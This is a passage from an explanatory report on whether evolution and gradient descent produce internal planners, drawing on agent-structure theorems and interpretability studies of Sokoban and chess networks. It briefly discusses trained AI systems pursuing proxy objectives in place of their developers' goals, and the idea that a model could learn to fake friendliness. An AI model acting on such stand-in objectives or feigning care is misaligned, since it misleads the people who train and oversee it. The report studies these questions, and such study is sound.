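Applying self-indication to evolution makes Non-hard Intelligence about 10^1000 times as likely as Hard Intelligence, and no realistic evidence from biology could outweigh that. Some philosophers accept this result, but Shulman and Bostrom note that others may object to drawing such a strong conclusion about the world from almost no observation. Anyone who shares that objection has to base the case for Non-hard Intelligence on evidence that could have turned out differently.

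### Evidence that escapes the selection effect

Observers must find that their own ancestors evolved intelligence, but they could exist without other intelligent animals on their planet. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the point with echolocation. If we start with even odds that it evolves on every planet like ours or on only 1 per cent of them, finding it here makes the first hypothesis 100 times as likely as the second, because humans could have existed without bats. Octopuses, crows and elephants provide the same kind of evidence about tool use and complex learning.

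The evidence covers only what happened after the lineages split. All these animals inherited nervous systems, which evolved once according to Shulman and Bostrom, and that step may have needed extraordinary luck. The shared ancestor may also have had a hidden feature that made later brains easier to evolve. For example, eyes evolved separately in many lineages, but they all use opsin proteins and some of the same regulatory genes.

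In slides on the same subject, Shulman lists possibilities that remain open. Human-level intelligence may evolve easily from a worm-like ancestor, it may be a hard step up from a crow or a chimpanzee, or the ancestor's nervous system may have been unusually easy to extend. A hard step from crow to human would matter a great deal for forecasting human-level AI, but much less for this argument, because a crow that plans is already an optimizer.

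The timing of human evolution also escapes the effect in part. Call a step hard if its expected time is longer than the whole period in which a planet can support life. If each hard step has a small, constant chance per year and they must happen in order, the chance of completing n of them within time t is proportional to t^n. Among planets that succeed within the habitable period t₀, the share that have done so by time t is therefore

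(t / t₀)^n.

Life on Earth has used about 4.4 of a possible 5.5 billion years, so the fraction of time used, t/t₀, is 0.8. With three hard steps, 51 per cent of successful planets would have finished this early. With seven, 21 per cent would have, which matches the figure Shulman and Bostrom quote from the economist Robin Hanson. The share drops to about 1 per cent with 20 steps and two in ten billion with 100. If the Earth would really have stayed habitable for another billion years, then evolution can't have needed hundreds of hard steps in a row.

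The same dates can also be used to argue that the path was hard, as the physicist Brandon Carter did. Before looking at the evidence, we have no reason to expect the typical time for intelligence to evolve to be close to the lifetime of a planet, so it is probably much shorter or much longer. If it were much shorter, we should have appeared sooner, so it is probably much longer and we were lucky. The formula also can't be used to distinguish a step that takes ten billion years on average from one that takes ten trillion, because on planets where intelligence evolves, both happen within the time available. One such step, such as the first nervous system, would be enough to make planners rare.

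### When learning is worth its cost

We can also ask in which conditions selection favours flexible behaviour. Biologists have studied this mostly for learning, which is simpler than planning.

Suppose an animal makes T choices in its life between red and blue berries, and only one colour is good to eat. Red is the good colour in a share p of generations, where p is at least one half. An animal born with a preference for red chooses correctly with a frequency of p. A learner guesses for its first s choices and is right with probability q after that. It also pays a cost c for the extra brain tissue. Their average scores are

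innate preference: p

learner: [s/2 + q(T − s)]/T − c.

The value of q depends on how well early experience predicts the rest of the animal's life. With s = 10 and c = 0.05, the learner does as follows.

| Choices in a life (T) | Reliability of experience (q) | Learner's score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.855 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.675 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.54 |

In a long, predictable life, learning beats an innate preference for red unless red is the good colour in more than 85.5 per cent of generations. An animal that makes only ten choices is better off with the innate preference, whatever that percentage is. If conditions change so fast that experience is a poor guide, learning does better only when the innate preference is little more accurate than a guess. If red is always the good colour, learning can't do better than the innate preference.

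Averages understate the value of learning, because a lineage multiplies from one generation to the next. Suppose an animal leaves 2 offspring if all its choices are right, 0.2 if all are wrong, and a proportional number in between. With p = 0.9, an animal with the innate preference averages 1.82 offspring and the learner in the top row averages 1.74. But over the long run the innate lineage grows by a factor of only 2^0.9 × 0.2^0.1 = 1.59 per generation, while the learner's lineage grows by a factor of 1.74 and eventually outnumbers it.

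Experiments on fruit flies support the main predictions. Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki let flies choose between two foods on which to lay eggs, one of which had earlier contained bitter quinine. They bred from flies that still avoided that food hours after the quinine had gone. From about the fifteenth generation, the flies were markedly better at this, and they also learned better with new foods. As their learning improved, their larvae became worse at competing for food. In an experiment published in 2009, Aimee Dunlap and David Stephens separately varied how reliable experience was and how predictable the best choice was over 30 generations. Some patterns of change favoured learning and others selected against it, as their model had predicted.

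Changes between generations play the same role here as a large N in the bit-counting model, and Chalmers's simulated learning rules became general only as he added tasks. Shulman and Bostrom mention two further disadvantages of intelligence, higher energy use and slower maturation, and point out that animals in very deadly environments have little time to benefit from what they learn. This helps explain why so many lineages have kept fixed responses.

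But a fly can learn to avoid a bitter food without comparing possible futures. Neither fly experiment tested for planning, so they support the premise about varied tasks but don't show that varied tasks lead to search.

### A small genome and a large brain

The human genome has about 3 billion DNA bases. Each base is one of four, which takes two bits, so the genome holds at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. A brain with 10^11 neurons and 1,000 connections per neuron has 10^14 connections. Even at one bit per connection, describing them all would take about 17,000 genomes. Natural selection therefore had to produce compact instructions for growing a brain that could learn what the genome had no room to specify.

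This bottleneck makes the premise about short programs hold for human evolution, because a genome has no room for separate answers to every situation a person might meet. Gradient descent has no such bottleneck. Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights. At 16 bits each, they take up 810 gigabytes, more than a thousand times the size of the genome. The model can store far more ready-made responses, so the pressure towards a general procedure is weaker.

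*Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, draws a similar contrast. Natural selection on our ancestors could add only a handful of bits of information per generation, while gradient descent adjusts billions of weights after each batch of text. Llama computes each token in about 500 serial steps. Yudkowsky and Soares's "wild guess" is that such a model is an enormous collection of fairly shallow patterns, with some deeper structures among them. They were describing models from 2024 that did not reason at length before answering.

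A footnote there gives another reason why natural selection might find planners more easily than gradient descent does. Genes can change the whole way an organism grows, whereas gradient descent adjusts the weights of a network with a fixed layout. But an engineer can choose a layout that makes search easy, such as one with a loop. Human evolution doesn't show which of these differences matters more.

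### Pope's two levels

Quintin Pope, one of the two critics of counting arguments discussed earlier, thinks the comparison between evolution and AI training starts at the wrong level. In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022), he points out that natural selection shaped people's values only indirectly, by selecting a learning process and reward circuitry (the parts of the brain that make some experiences reinforcing). The learning process then built the values out of experience. Once we know someone's learning process, reward circuitry and surroundings, we can learn nothing more about their values from their evolutionary history. Pope compares gradient descent to learning within a lifetime because it works directly on the network that acts.

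He adds that billions of people have gone through this learning, while our species evolved once, and that researchers can observe and experiment on this learning today. He roughly weighted the evidence on how inner values relate to an outer objective, giving 60 per cent to human learning, 4 per cent to evolution and the rest to other sources, such as economics and machine learning. He later moved a lot of weight to results from machine learning.

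Much of this criticism is about which objective a planner ends up with. The claim that planners appear at all still has support when training is compared to human learning instead of evolution. Nearly everyone learns to plan while growing up, so a learning process that adjusts a large network can produce a planner. But the example doesn't show how much this depends on the brain's evolved design, which ordinary training doesn't supply.

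Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the prediction that training will produce an inner process that suddenly improves much faster than training itself, as human culture outpaced human evolution. At two updates per second for 20 years, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates for each step of evolution. In most species, what an animal learns is lost when it dies, but human culture passes some of it on. Even if only one part in 10,000 survives, by Pope's estimate culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution.

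AI developers don't divide their effort like this. Pope cites a method with two levels of learning that used 10 to 40 times more computation in the inner loop, and later work that performed about as well after removing nearly all of that computation. Training on long chains of reasoning puts more steps inside each outer update, but a model that writes 10,000 tokens before it receives a score takes 10,000 inner steps, far fewer than 1.2 billion.

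Pope concludes that we have no reason to mention evolution in such forecasts once we understand why humans took off and see that AI development lacks that cause. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out most arguments from past cases, since their mechanisms never match exactly. The objection is fair in general, but a precedent is weaker evidence when its main cause is missing. Pope also overstates the difference between humans and other animals. Shulman and Bostrom note that wild crows pass on patterns of tool use, so some of what a crow learns outlives it too.

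### Sugar, sucralose and the inner objective

Yudkowsky and Soares use human evolution mainly as a warning about objectives. Our ancestors needed calories, and natural selection could more easily link the taste of sugar to an existing reward system than build in a concept of nutrition. Sweetness worked as a stand-in for nutrition while sweet things were nourishing. People then invented sucralose, which is sweet and has no calories. On this view, training will likewise leave an AI system with stand-ins for what its developers wanted, and pursuing those stand-ins will no longer produce what the developers wanted once the system has new options.

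*Risks from Learned Optimization* explains why human goals would be a poor match for the base objective, genetic fitness. Early humans couldn't infer from their senses that DNA existed, or how their actions affected their genetic fitness. To pursue fitness itself, they would have needed an inborn model of it, which takes many bits to specify. Humans can sense food and pain directly, so an objective based on them takes few bits.

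Pope turns this into an argument against the warning. Selection can act only on traits that vary, and no ancestral human had a concept of genetic fitness to value. Natural selection therefore couldn't make people care about it, and its failure isn't evidence of how hard the task is when the concept is available. A language model is trained on a lot of text about what people want. But a concept can be available without becoming the model's objective. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* notes that "do what's genuinely helpful" and "do what makes the human say you're being helpful" can fit the same training data.

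Pope also denies that modern human behavior shows how a trained system behaves in new conditions. People today grew up with contraceptives and sweeteners, so he treats ancestral and modern humans as separate training runs. This is convincing for learned values but less so for the taste for sugar, because genes that natural selection shaped in the ancestral environment still produce much the same taste in the modern one.

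Human learning doesn't remove the problem either. Pope grants that most people would refuse to press a button that stimulated their reward circuitry as strongly as possible but killed someone they loved, because they have learned to value things other than reward itself. He argues that what people learn to value is at least fairly predictable. For example, someone who grew up loving dogs probably won't want a world without them. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), a reply to the book, gives the example of a child raised where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest, who will very likely come to think so too.

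Both sides accept that the genome is a bottleneck but draw opposite conclusions. Barnett and colleagues argue that natural selection could influence behaviour only coarsely, through genes, so its odd results are no surprise, and that gradient descent's finer control should tie behaviour much more closely to the training data. Yudkowsky and Soares think the bottleneck is part of the reason humans are kind. Our ancestors did better if others saw them as good friends, and building people who really care about their friends was simpler than fitting a complete guide to faking friendship into a small genome. They think gradient descent does have room for such a guide. The two sides disagree about whether close control over behaviour in training also controls the objective behind it. The human case can't settle that, because natural selection never had such control.

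Others question whether humans have diverged from evolution's objective at all. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that intelligence has been a huge success by evolution's measure, since the human population has grown from fewer than 10 million before agriculture to more than 8 billion today. It adds that if learned optimizers commonly turned against the base objective, we should find the ruins of other intelligent species that died out. That test is weak, because no other species is known to have built anything that would leave ruins. The population figures show that different objectives can lead to much the same result for a long time, but not that people want what natural selection optimized for.

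Reviewers of the book disagree about the comparison. Transformer's *Book Review* praises its "elegant analogies to human evolution", while *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* finds that the analogies may obscure more than they reveal. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* suggests that training resembles animal breeding more than evolution in the wild. Breeders can watch the results, change what they select for and reject animals that turn out badly.

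Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, make a related argument against the view that competition will make AI systems selfish. People with foresight choose which systems to develop further, and they can select for docility, as they did with domestic animals. Boudry and Friederich expect serious danger if AI systems ever "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision, since selection would then work much as it does in the wild. Breeding is a better guide than wild evolution to how developers might influence a system's objective, but it can't show whether selection creates planners in the first place, because breeders start with animals that already have brains.

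## Proofs that good performance requires internal structure

Natural selection and gradient descent are only two of many kinds of search, and evidence about one transfers poorly to the other. A theorem could cover all of them by showing that every program that is short enough and performs well enough in varied environments must be structured like an agent. Any search that returned such a program would then have returned an agent. Whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure is known as the agent structure problem.

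The research group Dovetail works on this question, and its page *Agent structure problem* traces it to a short 2019 post by Scott Garrabrant. *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (Wentworth, 2022) made it better known. By then, Thomas Kwa had offered $5,000 for a precise statement with a proof.

### What the theorem would have to say

In Wentworth's version, a system that robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small range of possible states very probably contains a world model and a search process, with a probability that approaches one as systems grow or selection gets stronger. He uses "search process" in his usual broad sense, which doesn't require comparing alternatives, but the process must be a separate component that takes in a problem, returns a solution, and exchanges nothing else with the rest of the system.

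Wentworth gives no credit for proving that a system merely behaves as if it had a model. This excludes the Good Regulator theorem of 1970, often summarized as "every good controller contains a model of what it controls". Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, a controller that keeps its environment as orderly as possible follows a fixed rule, which could be to do the same thing in every state.

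Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, sketches the theorem in symbols. In his working definition, an agent has three parts, none of which a policy must have. A world model learns from observations which world the agent is in, a planning module proposes actions and uses the model to predict their results, and a representation of the agent's values selects the result that best fits those values.

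Now run every policy in every environment of a varied class for T steps, and let gap(π, T) be how far the overall performance of policy π falls short of the ideal. The filter keeps

{π : length(π) ≤ ℓ and gap(π, T) ≤ g}.

A performance requirement alone can't exclude lookup tables, because every good policy has a lookup table that acts identically for T steps. The length cap ℓ is meant to exclude these tables, since their length grows exponentially with T. The cap must be at least ℓ_agent, the length of an ideal agent, because a lower cap might exclude every good policy.

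Let structure(π) measure how agent-like a policy is inside, say from 0 for a lookup table to 1 for an ideal agent. Altair would like a function f such that every policy that passes the filter satisfies

structure(π) ≥ f(g, ℓ, T), where f → 1 as g → 0, ℓ → ℓ_agent and T → ∞.

Anyone who knew a network's size, its performance and how long it had run could then calculate a minimum degree of agent structure. The inequality is trivially true if f is always 0, so only the limit makes the claim informative. Altair warns that the limit may depend on how the three quantities approach their limiting values. For example, if T is fixed at five steps and each observation is one bit, a lookup table has only 32 rows and may be shorter than any agent, so any length cap that allows agents would also allow the table.

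Altair says this is not yet a conjecture because most of its terms are undefined, including the degree of structure, the planning module, the class of environments and the language in which to measure length. Even the length cap depends on knowing what an ideal agent is.

The cap also doesn't exclude short heuristics. Wall-following, for example, has almost no agent structure but would pass the filter in loop-free mazes. Only the performance requirement could exclude such a heuristic, and only if the class contains environments where it fails. Most of the difficulty is therefore in finding a class of environments where agents perform well but every good heuristic fails in some of them.

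### Ruling out finite lookup tables

*Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured*, written during a Dovetail fellowship, proves a small theorem of this kind that replaces the length cap with an endless sequence of finite environments, each containing the one before. A policy's performance in environment n is the sum of its chances of success over all combinations of starting state and goal in that environment. The faster this sum grows with n, the more robust the policy.

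A lookup table policy stores actions for finitely many inputs and takes one default action, d, for everything else. Each input includes the starting state and the goal, so a finite table can mention only some finite number, C, of these combinations. For every other combination, the policy takes action d at every step. Therefore

performance_n(table) ≤ C + performance_n(always d).

C stays fixed as the environments grow, so the table is ultimately no more robust than a policy that always takes its default action.

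Suppose each environment consists of corridors with a sign at every junction, where a wrong turn leads to a dead end. Environment n has one corridor for each possible sequence of 1 to n left and right signs. Environment 20 has 2,097,150 corridors, and always turning left solves 20 of them. A lookup table that covers every corridor of up to eight junctions and otherwise turns left solves 522. A policy that follows the signs solves every corridor.

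The proof assumes that each policy is a finite automaton that reads the history and the goal, then takes the action attached to the state where it stops. A policy that is more robust than every policy that always takes the same action can't be a lookup table, so it must take each of at least two actions on infinitely many inputs. A finite automaton can handle infinitely many inputs only by revisiting states, so some path to each of these actions must contain a loop. The post concludes that the automaton contains at least two distinct "classifying" cycles, one for each action.

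"Distinct" is a little misleading here, because an automaton that alternates between a "left" state and a "right" state has a single loop that serves both actions. The proof shows that the automaton sorts arbitrarily long inputs into at least two groups by something the inputs in each group have in common, whereas a finite table treats all inputs beyond some length alike.

The sign-following policy is very far from a planner. It needs just two states, one for each direction the latest sign can show, and it has no model of the corridors and compares no routes. The post describes the result as a starting point and says that loops point only "vaguely in the direction of agent structure". A similar result holds for pushdown automata, which have a simple unlimited memory, but more memory alone doesn't make a policy a planner.

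### Recovering a causal model from decisions

A different approach is to ask what a policy must know to perform well. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that has to keep making good decisions when its environment changes. The world model in the paper is a causal Bayesian network, which combines a diagram of arrows from causes to effects with the probability of each variable given its direct causes.

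The agent observes some of the variables, makes one decision and receives a utility. Before it decides, an intervention may fix, shift or flip the value of any variable, or make one of several such changes at random. The agent is told what has changed. Richens and Everitt assume that the decision doesn't affect the variables the utility depends on, and that the best policy depends on the distribution of those variables.

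They prove that, for almost all problems of this kind, the best policies under all such changes determine the complete causal network behind the utility, including variables the agent never observes. The exceptions are finely tuned problems. For example, a variable that affects only the spread of an outcome, and never its average, has no effect on decisions that maximize average utility.

An example shows how to extract the network. Suppose a diagnostic program has to call a patient infected or healthy without seeing any test results, and scores a point for each correct answer. We want to know p, the chance that an unvaccinated patient is infected. We tell the program that the patient is unvaccinated with probability q, and otherwise has been made healthy. The chance of infection is then qp, so the best answer switches from "healthy" to "infected" when q passes 1/(2p). If the program switches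 at q = 0.625, then p = 0.8. If we repeat the test with vaccinated patients and the program switches at 0.833, their chance of infection is 0.6. Changing the vaccination status changed the infection rate, so there must be a causal path from vaccination to infection.

In general, the switch comes at

q = 1 / (1 − Δ₁/Δ₂)

where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the advantages of one decision over the other under the two interventions. We know the utilities, so the switching point gives us the unknown probability.

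Real agents are not perfect. If the agent's expected utility always stays within δ of the best possible, the recovered probabilities P′ satisfy

|P′ − P| ≤ γ(δ), where γ(0) = 0 and γ grows in proportion to δ when δ is small.

Some weak causal arrows may be lost. The agent must also cope with interventions on every variable, which is a demanding requirement. It makes a single decision that doesn't affect its environment, so it has no sequence of actions to plan.

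### Recovering a world model from bets

Richens and colleagues then studied agents that act over many steps. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that "world model" is still an ambiguous term, used for everything from video generators to learned simulators. In the 2025 theorem, the term means an approximation of the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′.

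Richens and colleagues assume that the environment has finitely many states, that its probabilities never change, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that it sees the full state. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The agent receives a goal as input and follows a fixed rule without randomness. For every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Anyone who can query such a policy can then estimate each transition probability P with an error of at most

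√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 for goals of depth 101 and 0.007 for depth 10,001. Even an agent with a high failure rate reveals an accurate model if it keeps to that rate on long enough goals.

The extraction works by offering the agent bets. Suppose we want to know how often action a in state s leads to s′. We let the agent choose between two goals, each requiring it to try a in s 20 times. It can start with action a and then aim for at most k successes, or start with action b and aim for more than k. Its first action shows which bet it prefers. We raise k from 0 until the agent switches from b to a. If the true probability is 0.3, the chance of at most five successes is 42 per cent and the chance of at most six is 61 per cent, so a perfect agent switches at k = 6. The estimate is (6 − ½)/20 = 0.275. An agent with δ = 0.5 could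 switch anywhere from k = 5 to k = 7, which gives estimates between 0.225 and 0.325.

None of this applies to agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that a policy can choose actions perfectly for their next outcome and still put no limits on any transition probability. For example, if all actions have the same effects, every choice is equally good whatever the probabilities are.

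They also tested the extraction on simulated environments with 20 states and five actions. For goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 to 0.034 as the agents' training data grew from 500 steps to 10,000. The method worked even though every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. But these agents had an explicit world model by design and used it to plan. The experiment therefore tests whether the procedure can recover a world model, and gives no evidence that training produces a world model in an agent built without one.

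### Why a world model is not a planner

Having a world model makes planning possible. Richens and Everitt prove that a causal model is enough to work out good policies for any utility that depends on its variables. But a program can contain such a model without using it to work out policies. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

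The proof also treats the policy as a black box. A table listing the right action for every goal and history would reveal the same probabilities when tested with the same bets, so it would "contain a world model" in this sense. By Wentworth's standard, information in the behaviour is not enough to establish that the system has a world model as an internal component.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) makes the gap easier to see. It extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided that δ is below one half. Without that limit, an agent could choose between the two bets by tossing a coin, and its choice would reveal nothing. The paper also covers agents that can't see the full state, which removes one objection to applying the theorem outside simple simulations. In the proof, the agent compares the odds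 of the two bets before its first move and can then succeed by moving mostly at random, because the goals set no deadline and random moves eventually bring it back to the right state and action for another try.

A very simple program could therefore pass every test in the proof. It would store at most 500 transition probabilities for Richens's simulated environments, where each action has at most five possible outcomes. When offered a bet, it would compare k with the expected number of successes, choose its first action and then wander. We could extract an accurate world model from it, even though it would never compare two routes. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if the agent also had to reach its goals quickly.

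The wandering program would fail many other goals, such as ones that require a particular next state. Competence on every goal of depth n is much more demanding, because the number of goals grows roughly as 2^(2^(n × states × actions)). With two states, two actions and a depth of three, there are already 2^4096 goals, far too many for a table. A program under any realistic length cap would have to compute its actions from the goal it receives. Altair's length filter could therefore help close the gap, but nobody has proved that the computation has to compare plans. The theorem also doesn't support the third part of Altair's definition, that values are represented inside the agent, because its agents receive their goals from outside.

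Such broad competence may not be realistic. *World Models in Pieces* shows that no agent can be uniformly reliable on all possible goals in a complex environment. It proposes testing agents on carefully designed tasks to certify the parts of the world they model accurately. A theorem about planning would likewise probably have to cover only the situations in which a particular agent performs well.

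*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) comes closer to showing that good performance requires internal structure. According to the paper, earlier theorems show that an ideal controller can be written in terms of its beliefs, but not that a good controller needs such beliefs. The paper proves that an agent with low average regret on certain families of prediction tasks must have a predictive internal state. This relaxes the requirement that the agent perform well on every goal. But the tasks require the agent to predict what its actions will lead to, so the result doesn't show that the agent must choose between plans.

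*Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a proof about a transformer that moves through a branching tree to find a goal at the end of one branch. Part of the proof constructs a network that almost always makes the right move, for every tree up to a given depth. The network takes the first branch at a new junction, goes back up at a dead end, and takes an untried branch at a junction it has partly explored.

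This is depth-first search, but the network carries it out by moving through the tree, as a wall-follower moves through a maze. If the branches were lines of reasoning a model wrote out before answering, the same moves would amount to a search through options. But the training task was to search a tree, so the theorem shows that reinforcement learning can produce search when the task is a search, not that good performance on other tasks requires it.

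### Proposed counterexamples

In the comments on Wentworth's post, Alex Flint asked whether a single system that steers distant parts of the world without a world model or planning would disprove the claim. Wentworth said that it could in principle, but that he would first suspect a missing condition in the problem statement. He sets a higher bar for disproof than for proof, because a disproof has to rule out every framework that plausibly fits the real world, while a proof needs only one. Showing that the claim fails for arbitrary programs in arbitrary environments isn't enough, because the real world is much more orderly.

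Flint suggested several candidates:

- A nuclear bomb changes a large area in much the same way wherever it explodes.
- A pathogen makes people across the world cough.
- A program that exploits an unknown flaw in an operating system takes over computers across the internet.
- An animal species spreads from one place and changes the environments it colonizes.

Adam Jermyn answered that most of these are not robust. The bomb does the same thing whatever its surroundings and succeeds through its energy. The exploit works only until someone fixes the flaw, and people can develop immunity or vaccines against a pathogen that doesn't evolve. An agent that could plan would look for another way. Wentworth agreed that he had always meant robustness to be part of the premise. Including it is reasonable but makes the claim harder to test, since "robust" could come to mean whatever only planners can do.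 A definition fixed in advance, like the growth rate in the automata theorem, avoids this problem.

The spreading species is harder to dismiss, because natural selection can adapt it to new obstacles. Flint and Jermyn both found it confusing to say that natural selection has a world model and a planning process. Flint gave a similar example in which a computer sends out simple robots every day and builds the next day's by copying the most successful ones. None of the robots plans, but the whole system keeps steering towards its objective. In this report's terms, the robots are the programs and the computer is the base optimizer. To prove a theorem about the robots alone, one would have to specify how well they must perform without daily replacement.

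Flint's most precise example is a program that improves a plan without ever settling on a world model. At each step, it samples possible world models, scores how well each fits the evidence, and adjusts the plan slightly in the direction that would improve it under each model, giving more weight to the models that fit better. In the long run, he argues, this should produce the same plan as a program that first works out what the world is like and then plans. But the program's overall beliefs about the world would not be stored anywhere in its memory.

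This is a serious problem for Wentworth's version, which requires the world model and the search to be separate components. It is less of a problem for the claim that strong search returns optimizers, because the program still uses an objective to improve its plan. Flint concedes that his program would generally need more computation than one with separate parts, and suggests that it would be very interesting to prove that the most efficient version must keep modelling and planning apart. Such a proof would need a limit on running time. Altair's filter doesn't include one, because his T is the number of steps for which a policy acts, not the amount of computation it uses to choose each action.

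## How to tell whether a trained network searches internally

No one has yet proved which programs must search, so researchers have to look inside a network to find out whether it does. They have four main tests, listed from weakest to strongest. A network that doesn't search can pass the first three, and even the fourth leaves some doubt about whether the network as a whole searches.

| Test | Positive result | What else could explain it |
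|---|---|---|
| Extra thinking time | The network solves more problems if it gets more computation before acting | A heuristic that works by repetition |
| Reading | Internal activations reveal future moves | Information that the network holds but doesn't use |
| Editing | Changing those activations changes later moves as predicted | A plan that a fixed rule produced without comparing alternatives |
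| Recovering the algorithm | The weights show how the network generates options and chooses between them | A real search whose result other parts of the network overrule |

Thinking time can be a misleading sign of internal search. The recurrent maze network discussed earlier could solve much larger mazes when given more iterations, but it seems to have worked by filling in dead ends.

To read a network's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to its output), researchers usually train a small model, called a probe, to predict something from them. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that a probe could predict many future outputs of a model that only prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, although this takes no planning. A probe can also compute the answer itself rather than read it from the activations, so researchers compare it with probes given only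 the raw input or the activations of an untrained network.

Editing shows that the network uses the information, but not how the network produced it. Suppose a program traces the left-hand wall on an internal map, stores the whole route and then follows it. Editing the stored route would change where the program goes, even though it never compared two routes. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, where they define a plan as a sequence of future actions and search as generating several plans, evaluating them and selecting the best.

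### Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train networks on levels with four boxes, without giving them a model of the game or a planning routine. Their main network has three recurrent layers and runs them three times before each move. After a billion training steps, it solved 99 per cent of new levels of ordinary difficulty.

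Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour. When they made the trained agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, it solved about 5 per cent more medium-difficulty levels. A simpler recurrent network did not improve with the same delay. The main network's performance fell by only 3.5 per cent on levels with seven boxes. These results suggest a general method, but a repeated heuristic could also produce them.

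In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues looked for plans inside a network of the same design. For each square, they trained one probe to predict the direction from which the agent would next enter the square, and another to predict the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe used only the activations for that square, yet did far better than a probe given the raw board. The decoded plans grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Some followed an obvious route at first, then switched to a longer one when the obvious route was blocked. The plans became more accurate during five idle steps at the start of a level.

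They then edited the plans in levels designed with a short and a long route, where the agent normally took the short one. They changed the activations so that the probes would output "never" along the short route and point towards the long one. Edits at the last layer made the agent walk the long way in 98.8 per cent of cases and push a box the long way in 80.6 per cent. Edits of similar size based on untrained probes succeeded in 27.8 and 4.1 per cent of cases, and the first figure is high enough to show why such experiments need a control.

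On difficult standard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues could predict box movements 50 steps ahead with at least 90 per cent accuracy. They also found that a probe can predict well without revealing what controls behaviour. Their probe for the agent's own movements scored 72 out of 100 for prediction, but editing what it read changed the agent's action as intended in only 7 per cent of cases. The probe for box movements scored 86, and edits worked as intended in 49 per cent of cases. The network apparently plans mainly in terms of box movements, and the agent's steps follow from that plan.

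The same experiments partly explain why thinking time helps. The agent sometimes walks in a circle early in a level, although every step lowers its reward. Its plans are worse than usual when it starts a circle, and they improve faster while it is walking. Giving the agent six idle steps at the start removed about 75 per cent of the early circles. But Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network represents several plans at once or assigns a value to each. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network plans without searching.

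A year later, a second team led by Taufeeque recovered part of the algorithm from the weights. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, describe it roughly as follows:

1. The network marks the first squares of possible paths, leading away from the boxes and back from the targets.
2. On each pass, it extends these paths, preferring to continue straight ahead.
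3. Obstacles add negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it, so that another path can take over.
4. Where two paths would push a box from the same square in different directions, each weakens the other until the stronger one wins.

The network stores these paths in 59 of its 96 channels, which are grids with one number per square of the board. Erasing the memory in those 59 channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37. In a level with two equally good routes, both appeared at first, but the slightly stronger one soon suppressed the other. When the researchers cut the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active. After they made the weights that extend paths 1.4 times as strong, the agent solved a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 ones. Four other networks trained from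 different random starts had the same main parts.

This is much better evidence of search than the 2024 study had. The network generates alternatives, drops those that fail and chooses between the rest, though nobody programmed it to. Taufeeque and colleagues call it a mesa-optimizer, which is reasonable, but its internal objective is rudimentary. The network doesn't seem to score paths by length. It usually chooses short ones because they connect a box to a target first. The team also couldn't identify what 21 of the channels do.

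The architecture probably made this search easier for training to find. The network applies the same layers repeatedly, and its memory has the same layout as the board, so a rule for extending a path by one square works anywhere on the board. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a network without recurrent layers, so recurrence may not be essential.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

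Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network of the chess program Leela in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. Without its usual tree search, the network chooses a move in a single pass through 15 layers. They used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one doesn't, so that simple heuristics were less likely to be enough. They count each player's turn as one move, so the third move is the player's next move after the opponent's reply.

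The main method was to run the network on a chess puzzle and on a slightly altered position that called for a different move, then copy the activations for one square from the altered run into the original run. In the tenth layer, copying the square where the third move would land cut the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Among the squares not directly involved in the first move, the third move or the alteration, the most important one in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55.

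They also found that one of the network's attention heads, which move information between squares, carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Setting one number in this head to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, cut the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles. A probe predicted the third move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on an untrained network.

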